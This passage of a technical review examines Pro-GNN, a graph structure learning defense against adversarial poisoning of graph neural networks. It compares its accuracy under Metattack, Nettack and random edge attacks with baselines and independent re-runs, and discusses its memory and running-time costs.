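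| Graph | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN | No-graph baseline | Lead over GCN | Lead over no graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 22.2 | 7.6 |
| Citeseer | 56.9 | 59.9 | 57.2 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Pubmed | 75.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 86.8 | 84.1 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Polblogs | 49.2 | – | 48.7 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

The Polblogs row uses Pro-GNN-fs, the version without feature smoothness, because the blogs have no features. GCN-Jaccard can't run on Polblogs for the same reason.

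On the three citation graphs, the no-graph baseline beat all five of Pro-GNN's competitors at this rate, including the three defenses. Pro-GNN's lead over that baseline is therefore a better measure of what it achieved than its lead over the competitors. Jin and colleagues conclude that Pro-GNN can find useful structure even in a heavily poisoned graph, and the results support that for these graphs. How much it finds varies a lot. On Cora, Pro-GNN keeps about a third of the 21 points that a GCN gains from the clean graph, while on Pubmed it keeps most of the 3-point gain.

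At lower perturbation rates, the GCN is still more accurate than the no-graph baseline. The next table shows accuracy on Cora at each rate. Pro-GNN-two is a version that cleans the graph first and trains the classifier afterwards. The last row is Pro-GNN's accuracy minus the higher of the GCN's accuracy and the no-graph baseline's 62.1%.

| Model | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
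| GCN | 83.5 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 65.1 | 59.6 | 47.5 |
| GAT | 84.0 | 80.4 | 75.6 | 69.8 | 59.9 | 54.8 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 82.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 |
| Pro-GNN-fs | 83.4 | 82.8 | 77.9 | 76.0 | 68.8 | 56.5 |
| Pro-GNN-two | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 70.6 |
| Pro-GNN | 83.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 69.7 |
| Pro-GNN's lead over the better simple option | −0.5 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 7.6 |

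A defender with some validation labels could try both simple options and keep the better one, so the last row shows roughly what Pro-GNN adds for that defender. It adds nothing on the clean graph, about 11 points at rates of 15% and 20%, and less at 25%. Much of Pro-GNN's 22-point lead over the GCN at 25% comes from the GCN's sharp drop in accuracy.

The paper's claim that Pro-GNN consistently outperforms the other methods is a little too strong. GCN, GAT and RGCN were all slightly more accurate than Pro-GNN on clean Cora. On Citeseer at a 5% attack rate, GAT effectively tied Pro-GNN (72.89% to 72.93%), even though GAT has no defense and ran with default settings. On Cora at the same rate, GAT was within two points. Pro-GNN's advantage on these two graphs appears mainly at rates of 10% or more, where the attacker changes hundreds of edges.

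At low attack rates, the defense helped most on Polblogs. A 5% attack lowered the GCN from 95.7% to 73.1%, while Pro-GNN-fs scored 93.3%. GCN-SVD, which also relies on low rank, scored 89.1%. These results fit the earlier point that the nuclear norm works best on dense communities, since the average blog has about 27 neighbors, compared with about four for the average Cora paper. On the clean graph, however, Pro-GNN-fs scored 93.2%, 2.5 points below the GCN.

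On Pubmed, Pro-GNN's accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.8% as the perturbation rate rose from 0 to 25%. GCN-SVD's was almost as steady, falling from 83.4% to 82.7%. GCN-SVD is a crude low-rank filter, so its ability to neutralize most of the attack suggests that A-Meta-Self's changes to this graph were easy to detect. But even on the clean graph, GCN-SVD was less accurate than the no-graph baseline (84.1%), so it was not worth using.

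### Nettack and random edges

Jin and colleagues also tested the models against Nettack, which attacks chosen nodes. The targets were test nodes with more than ten neighbors (on Pubmed, a 10% sample of these), and Nettack made one to five changes for each target. Pro-GNN was the most accurate model on the targets in most cases. Its best result was on Citeseer with five changes per target, where it beat the GCN by 23 points and the other defenses by 11.

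This is a mild attack for such well-connected nodes. Zügner and colleagues set Nettack's budget to the target's number of neighbors plus two, because nodes with many neighbors are harder to flip. A node with 11 neighbors would get 13 changes under that rule, but at most five in the Pro-GNN test. When Nettack had the larger budget and could also edit features, it left only 1.4% of targets with 11 to 20 neighbors correctly classified. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that the budget needed to flip a node usually grows in proportion to its number of neighbors. The Pro-GNN test doesn't show how the defense would do if the false edges outnumbered the true ones, or if the targets had only two or three neighbors, as many papers in citation graphs do.

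The third attack added random edges, from 20% to 100% of the original number, so at the top rate half of the edges were false. Jin and colleagues report that Pro-GNN beat every competitor at every rate. Random edges are closer to the independent noise that Richard and colleagues assumed in their theorem about sparse, low-rank matrices, so the penalties have some theoretical support here. But random edges do far less harm per edge than edges chosen by an attacker. When Zügner and colleagues linked each target to random nodes of other classes, a GCN still classified 61% of the targets in Cora-ML correctly, compared with 1% after Nettack with the same budget.

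Jin and colleagues conclude from the three tests that Pro-GNN can defend against various types of attack, which matters because real attackers can use any type. But the three attacks are less varied than they look. Metattack and Nettack choose edges by their effect on nearly the same undefended surrogate, and the random attack picks edges at random. None of them is designed to find false edges that Pro-GNN would keep, such as edges inside dense groups, which hardly change the singular values.

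All three tests measure recovery from attacks that were not designed against Pro-GNN. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that such tests only measure how well a defense suppresses "a narrow subset of input perturbations". When they attacked defenses directly, including Pro-GNN, those defenses lost a large fraction of their reported gains. A defender who expects an attacker to run Metattack from a standard library can still learn something from the 2020 results, though other groups have had trouble reproducing the gains.

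### Which parts of Pro-GNN help

Jin and colleagues tested the parts of the objective in two ways. In the first, they gave one term a positive weight and set the other three weights to zero. On both Cora and Citeseer, the nuclear norm alone did better than any other single term, and only the full method beat it. Feature smoothness alone was also much better than the GCN. The classification loss alone helped at low perturbation rates but did worse as the rate rose. One would expect this if a few labels are not enough to expose the false edges.

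The result for the ℓ₁ norm alone is odd. It made little difference at low rates but beat the GCN at high ones, and Jin and colleagues say that it learns a better graph than the poisoned one. Yet with the other weights at zero, the objective treats each entry separately. For an existing edge, it minimizes

$$(1-s)^2+\alpha s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\quad\text{for } 0\le\alpha\le 2,$$

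and entries without an edge stay at zero. Every edge, true or false, ends with the same weight, so this version can't separate them. A more likely explanation is that weakening all the edges makes the GCN rely more on each node's own features. At s = ½, for example, a node's own features count twice as much as those of a neighbor with the same total edge weight. That moves the model toward the no-graph baseline, which is the better option on a heavily poisoned graph.

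The second kind of test removes one term and keeps the rest. Without the nuclear norm, accuracy on Cora at a 10% perturbation rate was more than 10% lower than with a well-chosen β. If that drop is in percentage points, Pro-GNN without the nuclear norm was about as accurate as the undefended GCN. Removing feature smoothness at the same perturbation rate lowered accuracy by only about one point (the Pro-GNN-fs row in the table above).

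At a 25% perturbation rate, feature smoothness becomes much more important on Cora. Without it, accuracy falls from 69.7% to 56.5%, below both GCN-Jaccard and the no-graph baseline. The loss is 2.6 points on Citeseer and almost none on Pubmed. Jin and colleagues present the nuclear norm as the most important penalty, and the results at moderate rates support this. But on the most damaged Cora graph, the low-rank, sparsity and classification terms could not produce a graph that was better than no graph without help from the features. The features were reliable in these tests because the attacks could not change them.

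### Learning jointly or in two steps

The comparison with Pro-GNN-two, which Jin and colleagues report only for Cora, supports joint training at low perturbation rates. At 5%, the joint version scored 82.3% and the two-step version 73.7%. At 15%, the gap was only one point. At 25%, the two-step version scored 70.6% and the joint version 69.7%, but that difference is smaller than the joint version's standard deviation of 1.7 points, so it is safest to treat the result as a tie.

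The two-step version's accuracy stays between 70% and 76% whatever the attacker does. On the clean graph, it scores about ten points below a GCN, and it is still worse than the GCN at a 5% perturbation rate. Cleaning by the penalties alone seems to remove a lot of useful structure along with the false edges. The classification loss may prevent some of this in the joint version, since reducing the weight of an edge that helps classify the labeled nodes would increase that loss.

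Pro-GNN-two, like GCN-Jaccard, finishes cleaning the graph before it trains the classifier, yet at the 25% rate it beats GCN-Jaccard by almost ten points. This counts against Jin and colleagues' explanation that GCN-Jaccard falls behind because cleaning a graph once, before training, cannot undo a carefully designed attack. At high rates, Pro-GNN's advantage over the older filters seems to come from the combination of penalties, or from weakening edges gradually instead of deleting them by a fixed rule. Joint training matters more when the graph is mostly intact and a defense can easily do more harm than good.

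### Edge weights and settings

Jin and colleagues checked whether Pro-GNN finds the false edges by plotting the distribution of learned weights for original and adversarial edges after Metattack. On Pubmed and Polblogs, the two graphs they show, the adversarial edges have much smaller weights. This is direct evidence that the method works as intended on those graphs, and that its accuracy doesn't come only from a better-trained classifier.

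The plots compare the shapes of the two distributions, though, not the numbers of edges. After a 5% attack, original edges outnumber false ones by at least about 19 to 1. If even a tenth of the original edges ended up with low weights, those edges alone would outnumber the false ones by about 2 to 1. The plots are also for Polblogs, which is dense and so suits the nuclear norm, and Pubmed, where the attack was the weaker approximation. Plots for Cora and Citeseer would have been a harder test, because those graphs are sparse and were given the full attack.

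In the last experiment, on Cora at a 10% perturbation rate, Jin and colleagues varied the four weights in the objective: α from 0.00025 to 0.064, β from 0 to 5, γ from 0.0625 to 16 and λ from 1.25 to 320. Accuracy peaked at intermediate values of α, β and λ. It fell sharply when α or λ was large, but large values of γ, the weight on the classification loss, did much less harm.

A defender therefore has to choose at least three of the weights with some care, without knowing how many edges the attacker changed. The tests handle part of this problem fairly. ChandlerBang's *Pro-GNN*, the paper's code repository, states that the experiments use the same settings at every perturbation rate for a given dataset, so Pro-GNN did not get separate weights for each strength of attack. The settings differ between datasets, so on a new graph the defender would have to choose them using validation nodes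 whose edges the attacker may have changed.

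## Independent re-runs of Pro-GNN

Several other research groups have run Pro-GNN, with conflicting results. One found almost no gain over an undefended GCN on Cora, while another came close to the accuracy that Jin and colleagues reported. All the groups also used transferred attacks.

### Metattack in the GSLB benchmark

The most detailed re-run at moderate attack rates comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *GSLB*, a benchmark of 16 graph structure learning methods. They took the largest connected part of Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs, poisoned each with Metattack at rates up to 20%, and trained Pro-GNN and seven other models on the poisoned graphs. The table compares their accuracies (in percent) on Cora with those originally reported.

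| Perturbation rate | GCN, original | GCN, re-run | Pro-GNN, original | Pro-GNN, re-run | Pro-GNN's lead, original | Pro-GNN's lead, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 83.7 | 83.0 | 84.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 70.4 | 74.4 | 79.0 | 72.6 | 8.6 | −1.8 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 65.2 | 76.4 | 65.7 | 11.3 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 59.6 | 62.0 | 73.3 | 61.1 | 13.7 | −0.9 |

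Pro-GNN's lead disappears for different reasons at low and high rates. At 5%, Pro-GNN was within a point of its original accuracy, but the GCN scored four points higher than in the original test, so there was less damage to repair. At 20%, the GCN gained only about two points, while Pro-GNN lost 12 and fell a point below the original no-graph baseline of 62.1%.

The poisoned graphs could still be repaired. GCN-Jaccard, which only deletes edges between dissimilar papers, scored 77.1% at the 15% rate and 70.7% at 20%, about 11 and 10 points more than Pro-GNN. Pro-GNN had beaten GCN-Jaccard at both rates in the original tests. STABLE and SUBLIME, two newer methods that learn the graph without labels, scored 76.4% and 75.3% at the 20% rate. Pro-GNN's results on Cora are an exception to Li and colleagues' conclusion that most graph-learning methods resist Metattack well, some of them better than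 dedicated defenses.

It is also an exception on Citeseer, but not on Polblogs:

| Graph and model | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, GCN | 76.6 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Citeseer, Pro-GNN | 73.4 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 65.4 | 57.5 |
| Polblogs, GCN | 95.6 | 80.6 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| Polblogs, Pro-GNN | 94.8 | 92.4 | 84.7 | 77.4 | 73.6 |

On Citeseer, Pro-GNN was less accurate than the GCN at rates up to 10% and tied with it at 20%, where both scored 57.5%. Jin and colleagues had reported 69.0% for Pro-GNN at the higher rate of 25%.

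Pro-GNN kept much of its gain on Polblogs. It beat the GCN by 11 to 13 points at perturbation rates from 5% to 15%, and by about 5 points at 20%. At the 5% rate, its accuracy was 92.4%, within a point of the original 93.3%. Its lead there was smaller than the original 20 points mainly because the GCN scored 80.6% instead of 73.1%. The result is again consistent with the nuclear norm's advantage on dense graphs.

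Li and colleagues also tested the methods on Cora and Citeseer with a random share of the features set to zero. They report that methods like Pro-GNN, which adjust the adjacency matrix directly, lost less accuracy than methods that compute each edge from the features of its two nodes. This favors Pro-GNN, but randomly missing words are a much milder problem than words chosen by an attacker.

*OpenGSL* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a second benchmark, also includes Metattack tests on Cora and Citeseer, with a GCN as the surrogate. It plots the results and concludes that most graph-learning methods lose accuracy more slowly than a GCN as the attack grows, with SUBLIME doing especially well. The discussion does not single out Pro-GNN. A slow decline is weak evidence of a useful defense, because a classifier that ignores the graph loses no accuracy.

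### Re-runs at a 25% rate and above

Two teams that proposed competing defenses re-ran Pro-GNN at a 25% perturbation rate, the highest in the original tests. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution*, used the same data splits as Jin and colleagues and generated the attacks with DeepRobust. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, used five graphs and five kinds of attack. The table shows the Metattack results. The last column subtracts the no-graph accuracy that Jin and colleagues measured, so it is approximate for tests that may have used other splits.

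| Graph | Tested by | GCN | Pro-GNN | Lead over GCN | Lead over no graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Jin and colleagues | 47.5 | 69.7 | 22.2 | 7.6 |
| Cora | Liu and colleagues | 54.1 | 72.2 | 18.1 | 10.1 |
| Cora | Jia and colleagues | 53.1 | 63.4 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Citeseer | Jin and colleagues | 56.9 | 69.0 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Citeseer | Liu and colleagues | 56.2 | 67.2 | 11.0 | 3.4 |
| Citeseer | Jia and colleagues | 57.6 | 66.3 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
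| Pubmed | Jin and colleagues | 75.5 | 86.8 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Pubmed | Jia and colleagues | 46.1 | 72.1 | 26.0 | −12.0 |
| Polblogs | Jin and colleagues | 49.2 | 63.2 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| Polblogs | Jia and colleagues | 63.1 | 65.2 | 2.1 | 13.4 |

The results from Liu and colleagues are close to the original ones on both graphs they tested, but they are hard to reconcile with the GSLB results on Cora. The GCN scored 54.1% under their 25% attack and 62.0% under GSLB's 20% attack, yet Pro-GNN scored 11 points higher in their test than in GSLB.

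Jia and colleagues' results on Cora fall in between. Pro-GNN beat the GCN by ten points but was barely more accurate than the original no-graph baseline. GCN-Jaccard scored 75.3% in the same test, 12 points more than Pro-GNN.

The original results look most fragile on Pubmed. In the original test, the approximate A-Meta-Self attack left the GCN at 75.5% accuracy. In both later papers, Metattack at the same rate pushed it below 50%. Neither paper explains the difference, but the later attacks probably used a stronger version. In the 2025 test, Pro-GNN recovered much of the loss, reaching 72.1%, still 12 points below the original no-graph baseline. Pro-GNN's near-constant accuracy on Pubmed in 2020 therefore seems to be due in large part to a weak attack.

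Liu and colleagues also tested perturbation rates of 50% and 75%, beyond the original range. On Cora, Pro-GNN fell to 38.9% and then 24.3%, compared with 33.6% and 22.9% for the GCN. On Citeseer, its lead was eight points at 50% and gone at 75%. At both rates it was far below the no-graph baseline. Pro-GNN assumes that most of the edges it receives are genuine, which is much less accurate at these rates. If four out of five changes are insertions, about 31% of the poisoned graph's edges are false at the 50% rate and 41% at the 75% rate. Attacks this large are unrealistic for most graphs, but they help show where the method stops working. Several newer defenses still scored above 60% on Cora at the 75% rate.

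Among the other attacks in the 2025 test, Pro-GNN's lead over the GCN was larger against Nettack than against random edge changes. Against Nettack, which targeted nodes with more than ten neighbors, Pro-GNN beat the GCN by 12 points on Cora and 20 on Citeseer. The Citeseer lead is close to the 23 points that Jin and colleagues reported for five changes per target. Against random edge changes, Pro-GNN led by five points on Polblogs and by at most two on the three citation graphs.

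Jia and colleagues also used two attacks on overall accuracy that were not in the Pro-GNN paper. DICE uses the true labels to choose which edges to add and delete, like the simple baseline in Zügner and Günnemann's test. Under DICE, Pro-GNN was slightly less accurate than the GCN on Cora and Pubmed. MINMAX chooses edges by gradient steps while the model under attack keeps retraining. Under MINMAX, Pro-GNN was 14 points more accurate than the GCN on Pubmed but 9 points less accurate on Polblogs (60.7% against 70.1%). Polblogs was Pro-GNN's most reliable graph under Metattack in GSLB, so a defense can evidently do well against one transferred attack and do worse than an undefended GCN against another on the same graph.

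### Possible causes of the disagreement

The results on Cora range from no gain to a gain of 18 points, and no published experiment isolates the cause of this variation. Some of the suggested differences between the tests are documented, and the rest are guesses.

The attacked graphs are one likely difference, since Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both describe generating their own. Judging by the GCN's accuracy at the 5% and 10% rates, the GSLB attacks on Cora also seem to have done less damage than those of 2020. GCN-Jaccard, STABLE and SUBLIME all scored higher in GSLB at the 15% rate than at 10%, so individual attacked graphs may differ in difficulty by a point or more. These differences probably don't explain Pro-GNN's 12-point drop, though, because GCN-Jaccard scored five points higher at the 20% rate than it did in 2020, and Pro-GNN's feature smoothness term penalizes the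 same edges that GCN-Jaccard deletes.

The data splits or the tuning of the GCN must also have differed, at least on Citeseer, because the GCN's accuracy with no attack was 76.6% in GSLB and 72.0% in the original tests. Liu and colleagues used the original splits and got results close to the original ones, which fits this explanation.

Pro-GNN's own settings are a plausible cause, but this is conjecture because the GSLB paper does not give the penalty weights for its attack tests. With very light penalties, the learned graph stays close to the poisoned one and Pro-GNN behaves much like a GCN. On Cora, Pro-GNN's accuracy in GSLB stayed within two points of the GCN's at every rate, as expected if the penalties were too weak for that graph.

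The implementation could also matter. Li and colleagues built Pro-GNN into their own library, and even the original paper and the DeepRobust code differ in some details. But their version is unlikely to have been simply broken, because it showed gains on Polblogs.

The 2024 result shows that the original gains at a 25% rate can be reproduced independently. But that test and GSLB used different splits, different attacked graphs and possibly different settings, so comparing them cannot show which of these caused their results to differ. Training both implementations with the same penalty weights on the same attacked graphs would show this. If the penalty weights explain the difference, the GSLB results may be the better guide for a defender with a new graph, who has no published weights to copy.

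### Accuracy on clean graphs

A defender often doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the graph, so it matters how much accuracy Pro-GNN loses on a clean one. On citation graphs, the loss is small. With the standard 20 labels per class, Pro-GNN scored 80.3% on Cora in both GSLB and OpenGSL, one to two points below the GCN. On Citeseer, it was 2.9 points below the GCN in GSLB and level with it in OpenGSL. On Pubmed, it was 0.4 points ahead of the GCN in OpenGSL and ran out of memory in GSLB.

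The losses can be much larger on graphs where neighbors usually belong to different classes. In the table, the results for Actor, Wisconsin, Cornell and Texas come from Li and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhou and colleagues. A dash means the benchmark has no result.

| Graph | Nodes | Same-class edges | GCN | Pro-GNN | No-graph baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog | 5,196 | 40% | 76.1 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
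| Wiki-cooc | 10,000 | 34% | 92.0 | 89.1 | – |
| Flickr | 7,575 | 24% | 61.6 | 52.9 | – |
| Actor | 7,600 | 22% | 30.0 | 22.4 | 35.5 |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 18% | 57.5 | 62.5 | 84.7 |
| Cornell | 183 | 12% | 47.8 | 54.1 | 71.4 |
| Texas | 183 | 6% | 57.8 | 48.4 | 80.3 |
| Roman-empire | 22,662 | 5% | 70.4 | 56.2 | 66.0 |

Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin are small sets of linked web pages from university computer science departments. Pro-GNN lost nine points on Texas but gained five or six on the other two. These differences mean little because the sets have so few pages, and Pro-GNN's standard deviation on Texas was 12 points. The losses on Actor, Flickr and Roman-empire are stronger evidence because those graphs are larger and the standard deviations are below one point.

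The results on Roman-empire show why Pro-GNN's assumptions can do harm. Each node in this graph is a word in a Wikipedia article, edges join words that are adjacent or grammatically related, and the label is the word's syntactic role. Neighboring words rarely have the same role, but they still help predict each other's roles. For example, "the" suggests that a noun will follow. The GCN gained about four points from these edges. Pro-GNN, which favors edges between nodes with similar features, scored ten points below a GCN with no edges. None of the 13 methods in OpenGSL beat the ordinary GCN on this graph.

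Poor settings may account for some of these losses. Zhou and colleagues gave every method the same search budget on each dataset and kept to published settings where they existed. But for Pro-GNN, the search ranges in their paper include only one setting specific to the method, the learning rate of the adjacency matrix. They omit the four weights in the objective, which Jin and colleagues chose separately for each of their datasets. Weights that suit citation graphs could easily be wrong for a graph of words.

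Another GSLB experiment suggests that the original edges contribute to Pro-GNN's low accuracy. Li and colleagues discarded each graph's edges, linked every node to the nodes with the most similar features, and started Pro-GNN from that graph. Its accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.9% on Texas, from 22.4% to 31.6% on Actor, and by at least 10 points on Cornell and Wisconsin. Pro-GNN evidently could not change the original graph that much by itself. Even with the new starting graph, it was less accurate on all four datasets than an ordinary GCN using the same feature-based graph.

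### Same-class edges in the learned graph

Papers on graph learning often suggest that a good learned graph has more edges within classes than the original, but the share of such edges does not consistently track accuracy, so it may be a poor way to judge a defense. Zhou and colleagues compared the graphs that different methods learned from the same clean data and computed the correlation between the share of same-class edges and accuracy for each dataset. It was 0.86 on BlogCatalog and 0.87 on Flickr, but only 0.29 on Cora, and it was negative on Citeseer (−0.50) and Wiki-cooc (−0.84).

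Each correlation is based on few methods, so the individual values are rough. The graphs were also clean, so the experiment does not test whether removing an attacker's cross-class edges helps. But the results mean that a higher share of same-class edges is not enough to show that a defense has learned a better graph.

The graph that Pro-GNN learned from clean Cora in GSLB is an extreme case. In the original graph, 0.14% of the possible pairs share an edge, and 81% of the edges join papers on the same topic. In the learned graph, 57% of the possible pairs share an edge, and only 20% of the edges join papers on the same topic, compared with 18% if every pair were linked. This density is surprising for a method that is supposed to learn a sparse graph, but these percentages count weak and strong edges equally.

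The objective can produce many such faint edges. In the example with two triangles, the ℓ₁ step removed them with a threshold of 0.2, but the largest α in the original experiments, 0.064, would remove only weights below about 0.032. The remaining weights can still matter in total. At a density of 57%, each paper has about 1,500 neighbors. If their weights averaged 0.01, they would total about 15, compared with about four for the paper's real citations.

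Experiments in OpenGSL suggest that the weights can nevertheless carry useful information. Zhou and colleagues trained new classifiers from scratch on the graphs that Pro-GNN had learned. On Cora, a new GCN scored 82.6%, compared with 80.3% for the classifier that Pro-GNN had trained along with the graph. Label propagation, which spreads the known labels along edges and ignores features, improved from 60.3% on the original graph to 75.9% on the learned one. Some of this improvement probably comes from the features, since Pro-GNN uses them to set the edge weights. On Flickr, however, a new GCN scored 47.3% on the learned graph and 61.6% on the original.

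## Running time and memory

Pro-GNN learns a weight for every pair of nodes, including pairs that share no edge, and repeatedly decomposes the whole weight matrix. Its memory use therefore grows with the square of the number of nodes, and its running time with the cube. Zhou and colleagues found that it took 190 times as long as a GCN on Cora, which made it the slowest method they timed. Three teams have tried it on graphs with more than 24,000 nodes, and none got a result.

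### Memory

An ordinary GCN needs only a list of edges. Pubmed has about 44,000 edges among 19,717 nodes, so only 0.02% of the entries in its adjacency matrix are nonzero, and a list of them takes one or two megabytes. Pro-GNN can't use this shortcut, because the low-rank step creates weights between nodes that never shared an edge, and the decomposition itself produces dense matrices. With 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, one dense matrix needs

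$$4N^2\ \text{bytes}\;\approx\;1.6\text{ GB for Pubmed},\quad 115\text{ GB for ogbn-arxiv},$$

where ogbn-arxiv is a citation graph of 169,343 papers. The same matrix for Cora takes only 25 MB.

Training keeps several of these matrices in memory at once: A, S, the gradient of S, its momentum, two matrices of singular vectors and the normalized matrix that the GCN uses for pooling. In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured a peak of 17,518 MB for Pro-GNN on Pubmed, the size of nearly 12 dense matrices. Their undefended GCN used 1,484 MB, almost exactly the size of one, probably because it also stored the graph as a dense matrix. If so, a GCN that used an edge list would need far less.

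The table applies the factor of 12 to other graphs and compares the estimates with what happened when researchers ran Pro-GNN on them.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | One dense matrix | Twelve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-cooc | 10,000 | 2,243,042 | 0.4 GB | 5 GB | Finished (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 1.6 GB | 19 GB | Finished (Zhou and colleagues, Jia and colleagues); out of memory (Li and colleagues) |
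| Roman-empire | 22,662 | 32,927 | 2.1 GB | 25 GB | Finished (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Amazon-ratings | 24,492 | 93,050 | 2.4 GB | 29 GB | Out of memory or over 24 hours (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Questions | 48,921 | 153,540 | 9.6 GB | 115 GB | Out of memory or over 24 hours (Zhou and colleagues) |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,157,799 | 115 GB | 1,376 GB | Out of memory (Li and colleagues, Jia and colleagues) |

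The number of edges has little effect on Pro-GNN's running time and memory use. Pro-GNN finished on Wiki-cooc but not on Amazon-ratings because Wiki-cooc has fewer than half as many nodes, even though it has 24 times as many edges.

Zhou and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a 12 GB GPU and moved methods that needed more memory to an 80 GB one. By the estimate above, 80 GB is enough for about 41,000 nodes, so Questions would not have fit. Amazon-ratings should have fit, so Pro-GNN more likely hit the time limit there. Roman-empire seems to have been close to the limit too, since Pro-GNN no longer finished when Zhou and colleagues replaced the dataset's edges with links between nodes with similar features.

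Pro-GNN's failure on Pubmed in GSLB is harder to explain. Li and colleagues used Nvidia 3090 and A100 GPUs, and even the smaller 3090 has 24 GB of memory, more than the 17.5 GB that Pro-GNN needed in the 2026 test. Their implementation may have kept more matrices in memory at once. Pubmed is therefore near the upper limit for Pro-GNN on a single ordinary GPU, and whether it runs depends on the code.

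### Time

A full singular value decomposition of an N by N matrix takes a number of operations proportional to N³, so one decomposition takes about (19,717 / 2,485)³ ≈ 500 times as many operations for Pubmed as for Cora. Li and colleagues list Pro-GNN's complexity as O(N²), which matches the number of edge weights but leaves out the decomposition. The feature smoothness term also takes many operations, about N²F for F features, but with Pubmed's 500 features that is about 1/40 of N³.

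The most recent timings come from the 2026 paper by Jia and colleagues, who ran each method on Pubmed after a 10% Metattack and added any preprocessing time to the time for 200 training epochs. GNNGuard is a defense that filters edges by feature similarity each time the GNN pools.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Multiple of GCN | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.30 | 1 | 1,484 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 3.46 | 1.5 | 1,490 |
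| KCES | 6.40 | 2.8 | 1,539 |
| GCN-SVD | 6.55 | 2.8 | 6,266 |
| RGCN | 9.56 | 4.2 | 8,950 |
| GNNGuard | 415.23 | 181 | 9,689 |
| Pro-GNN | 7,340.23 | 3,191 | 17,518 |

Pro-GNN took just over two hours, or about 37 seconds per epoch. GCN-SVD also uses a low-rank approximation, but it computes it only once, before training, and needs only the largest singular values, so the whole run took under seven seconds. The extra time did not make Pro-GNN more accurate than the simple filters. In the same team's test with a 25% Metattack on Pubmed, GCN-Jaccard was 12 points more accurate than Pro-GNN.

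The multiple of 3,191 on Pubmed is much larger than the 190 that Zhou and colleagues measured on Cora. Some increase is expected with a larger graph, but the tests used different hardware and code, so comparing the two figures doesn't establish how fast running time grows with graph size. Small matrices also leave much of a GPU idle, so between small graphs, running time grows less than the amount of computation does.

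Even with more memory, Pro-GNN would be too slow to be practical on ogbn-arxiv. A decomposition for that graph takes about 630 times as many operations as one for Pubmed. If the time per epoch grew in proportion, 200 epochs would take about 54 days.

### Cheaper ways to learn a graph

The most direct way to reduce the computation is a truncated decomposition, which computes only the k largest singular values and their vectors. For a dense matrix, this takes roughly N²k operations, so with k = 100 on Pubmed it would take about 200 times fewer operations than N³. It gives the same result as the full decomposition if soft-thresholding would have set all the other singular values to zero. In the example with two triangles, the threshold of 0.75 removed two of the four nonzero values, so computing only the top two would have been enough.

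In a single pass of Pro-GNN, however, the threshold is much smaller, only 0.015 with a step size of η = 0.01 and β = 1.5. The full method would slightly reduce a singular value of 0.5, while a truncated version would delete it if it were not one of the k largest. The distance term would then start to restore the lost detail, and the next pass would delete it again. The truncated method is therefore closer to GCN-SVD's hard cut than to Pro-GNN's gradual shrinking. A hard cut can remove useful structure, as GCN-SVD's low accuracy on clean Pubmed suggests.

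Truncation can also save memory. A matrix of rank k is the product of two thin matrices with k columns each, so storing it takes 2Nk numbers instead of N². With k = 100, that is 16 MB for Pubmed and 135 MB for ogbn-arxiv. A GNN can pool with the two thin matrices without building the full one. But Pro-GNN's ℓ₁ penalty and its limit of 0 to 1 apply to individual edge weights, and checking every weight means computing all N² of them, so a method that stores only the thin matrices has to drop or approximate both.

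*Speedup Robust Graph Structure Learning with Low-Rank Information* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) presents LRGNN, which uses low-rank information to speed up graph learning. According to Li and colleagues, LRGNN learns the edge weights directly, as Pro-GNN does. It has terms for feature smoothness and community structure but none for sparsity. Li and colleagues give its complexity as O(N²), so it may avoid most of the time spent on decomposition but still has to handle a value for every pair of nodes, which would remain a problem on a graph the size of ogbn-arxiv.

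*GARNET* (2022) avoids the dense matrix. It computes a spectral embedding, which describes each node by a short list of numbers taken from the graph's main patterns. It then uses a probabilistic model to keep the edges that contribute most to the likelihood of the data, and an ordinary GNN trains on the resulting sparse graph. Time and memory grow almost in proportion to the size of the graph. *GARNET* reports that it runs up to 14.7 times faster than earlier defenses on graphs such as Cora and can handle graphs with millions of nodes, while earlier defenses ran out of memory at 20,000.

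GARNET gives up joint training. It finishes the graph before the classifier starts training, so the classification loss cannot help preserve edges that are useful for classifying the labeled nodes. In the original Cora tests, separating the two steps lowered Pro-GNN's accuracy by almost nine points at a 5% perturbation rate. GARNET chooses edges by a different rule, so it could lose less accuracy.

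Another option is to keep joint training but learn weights only for a limited set of candidate edges. Pubmed has about 194 million pairs of nodes, and the methods that Li and colleagues survey reduce this number in three ways:

- **Existing edges only.** This leaves about 44,000 weights on Pubmed. The defense can weaken false edges but cannot restore deleted ones. Since Metattack mostly inserts edges, it could still undo most of that attack.
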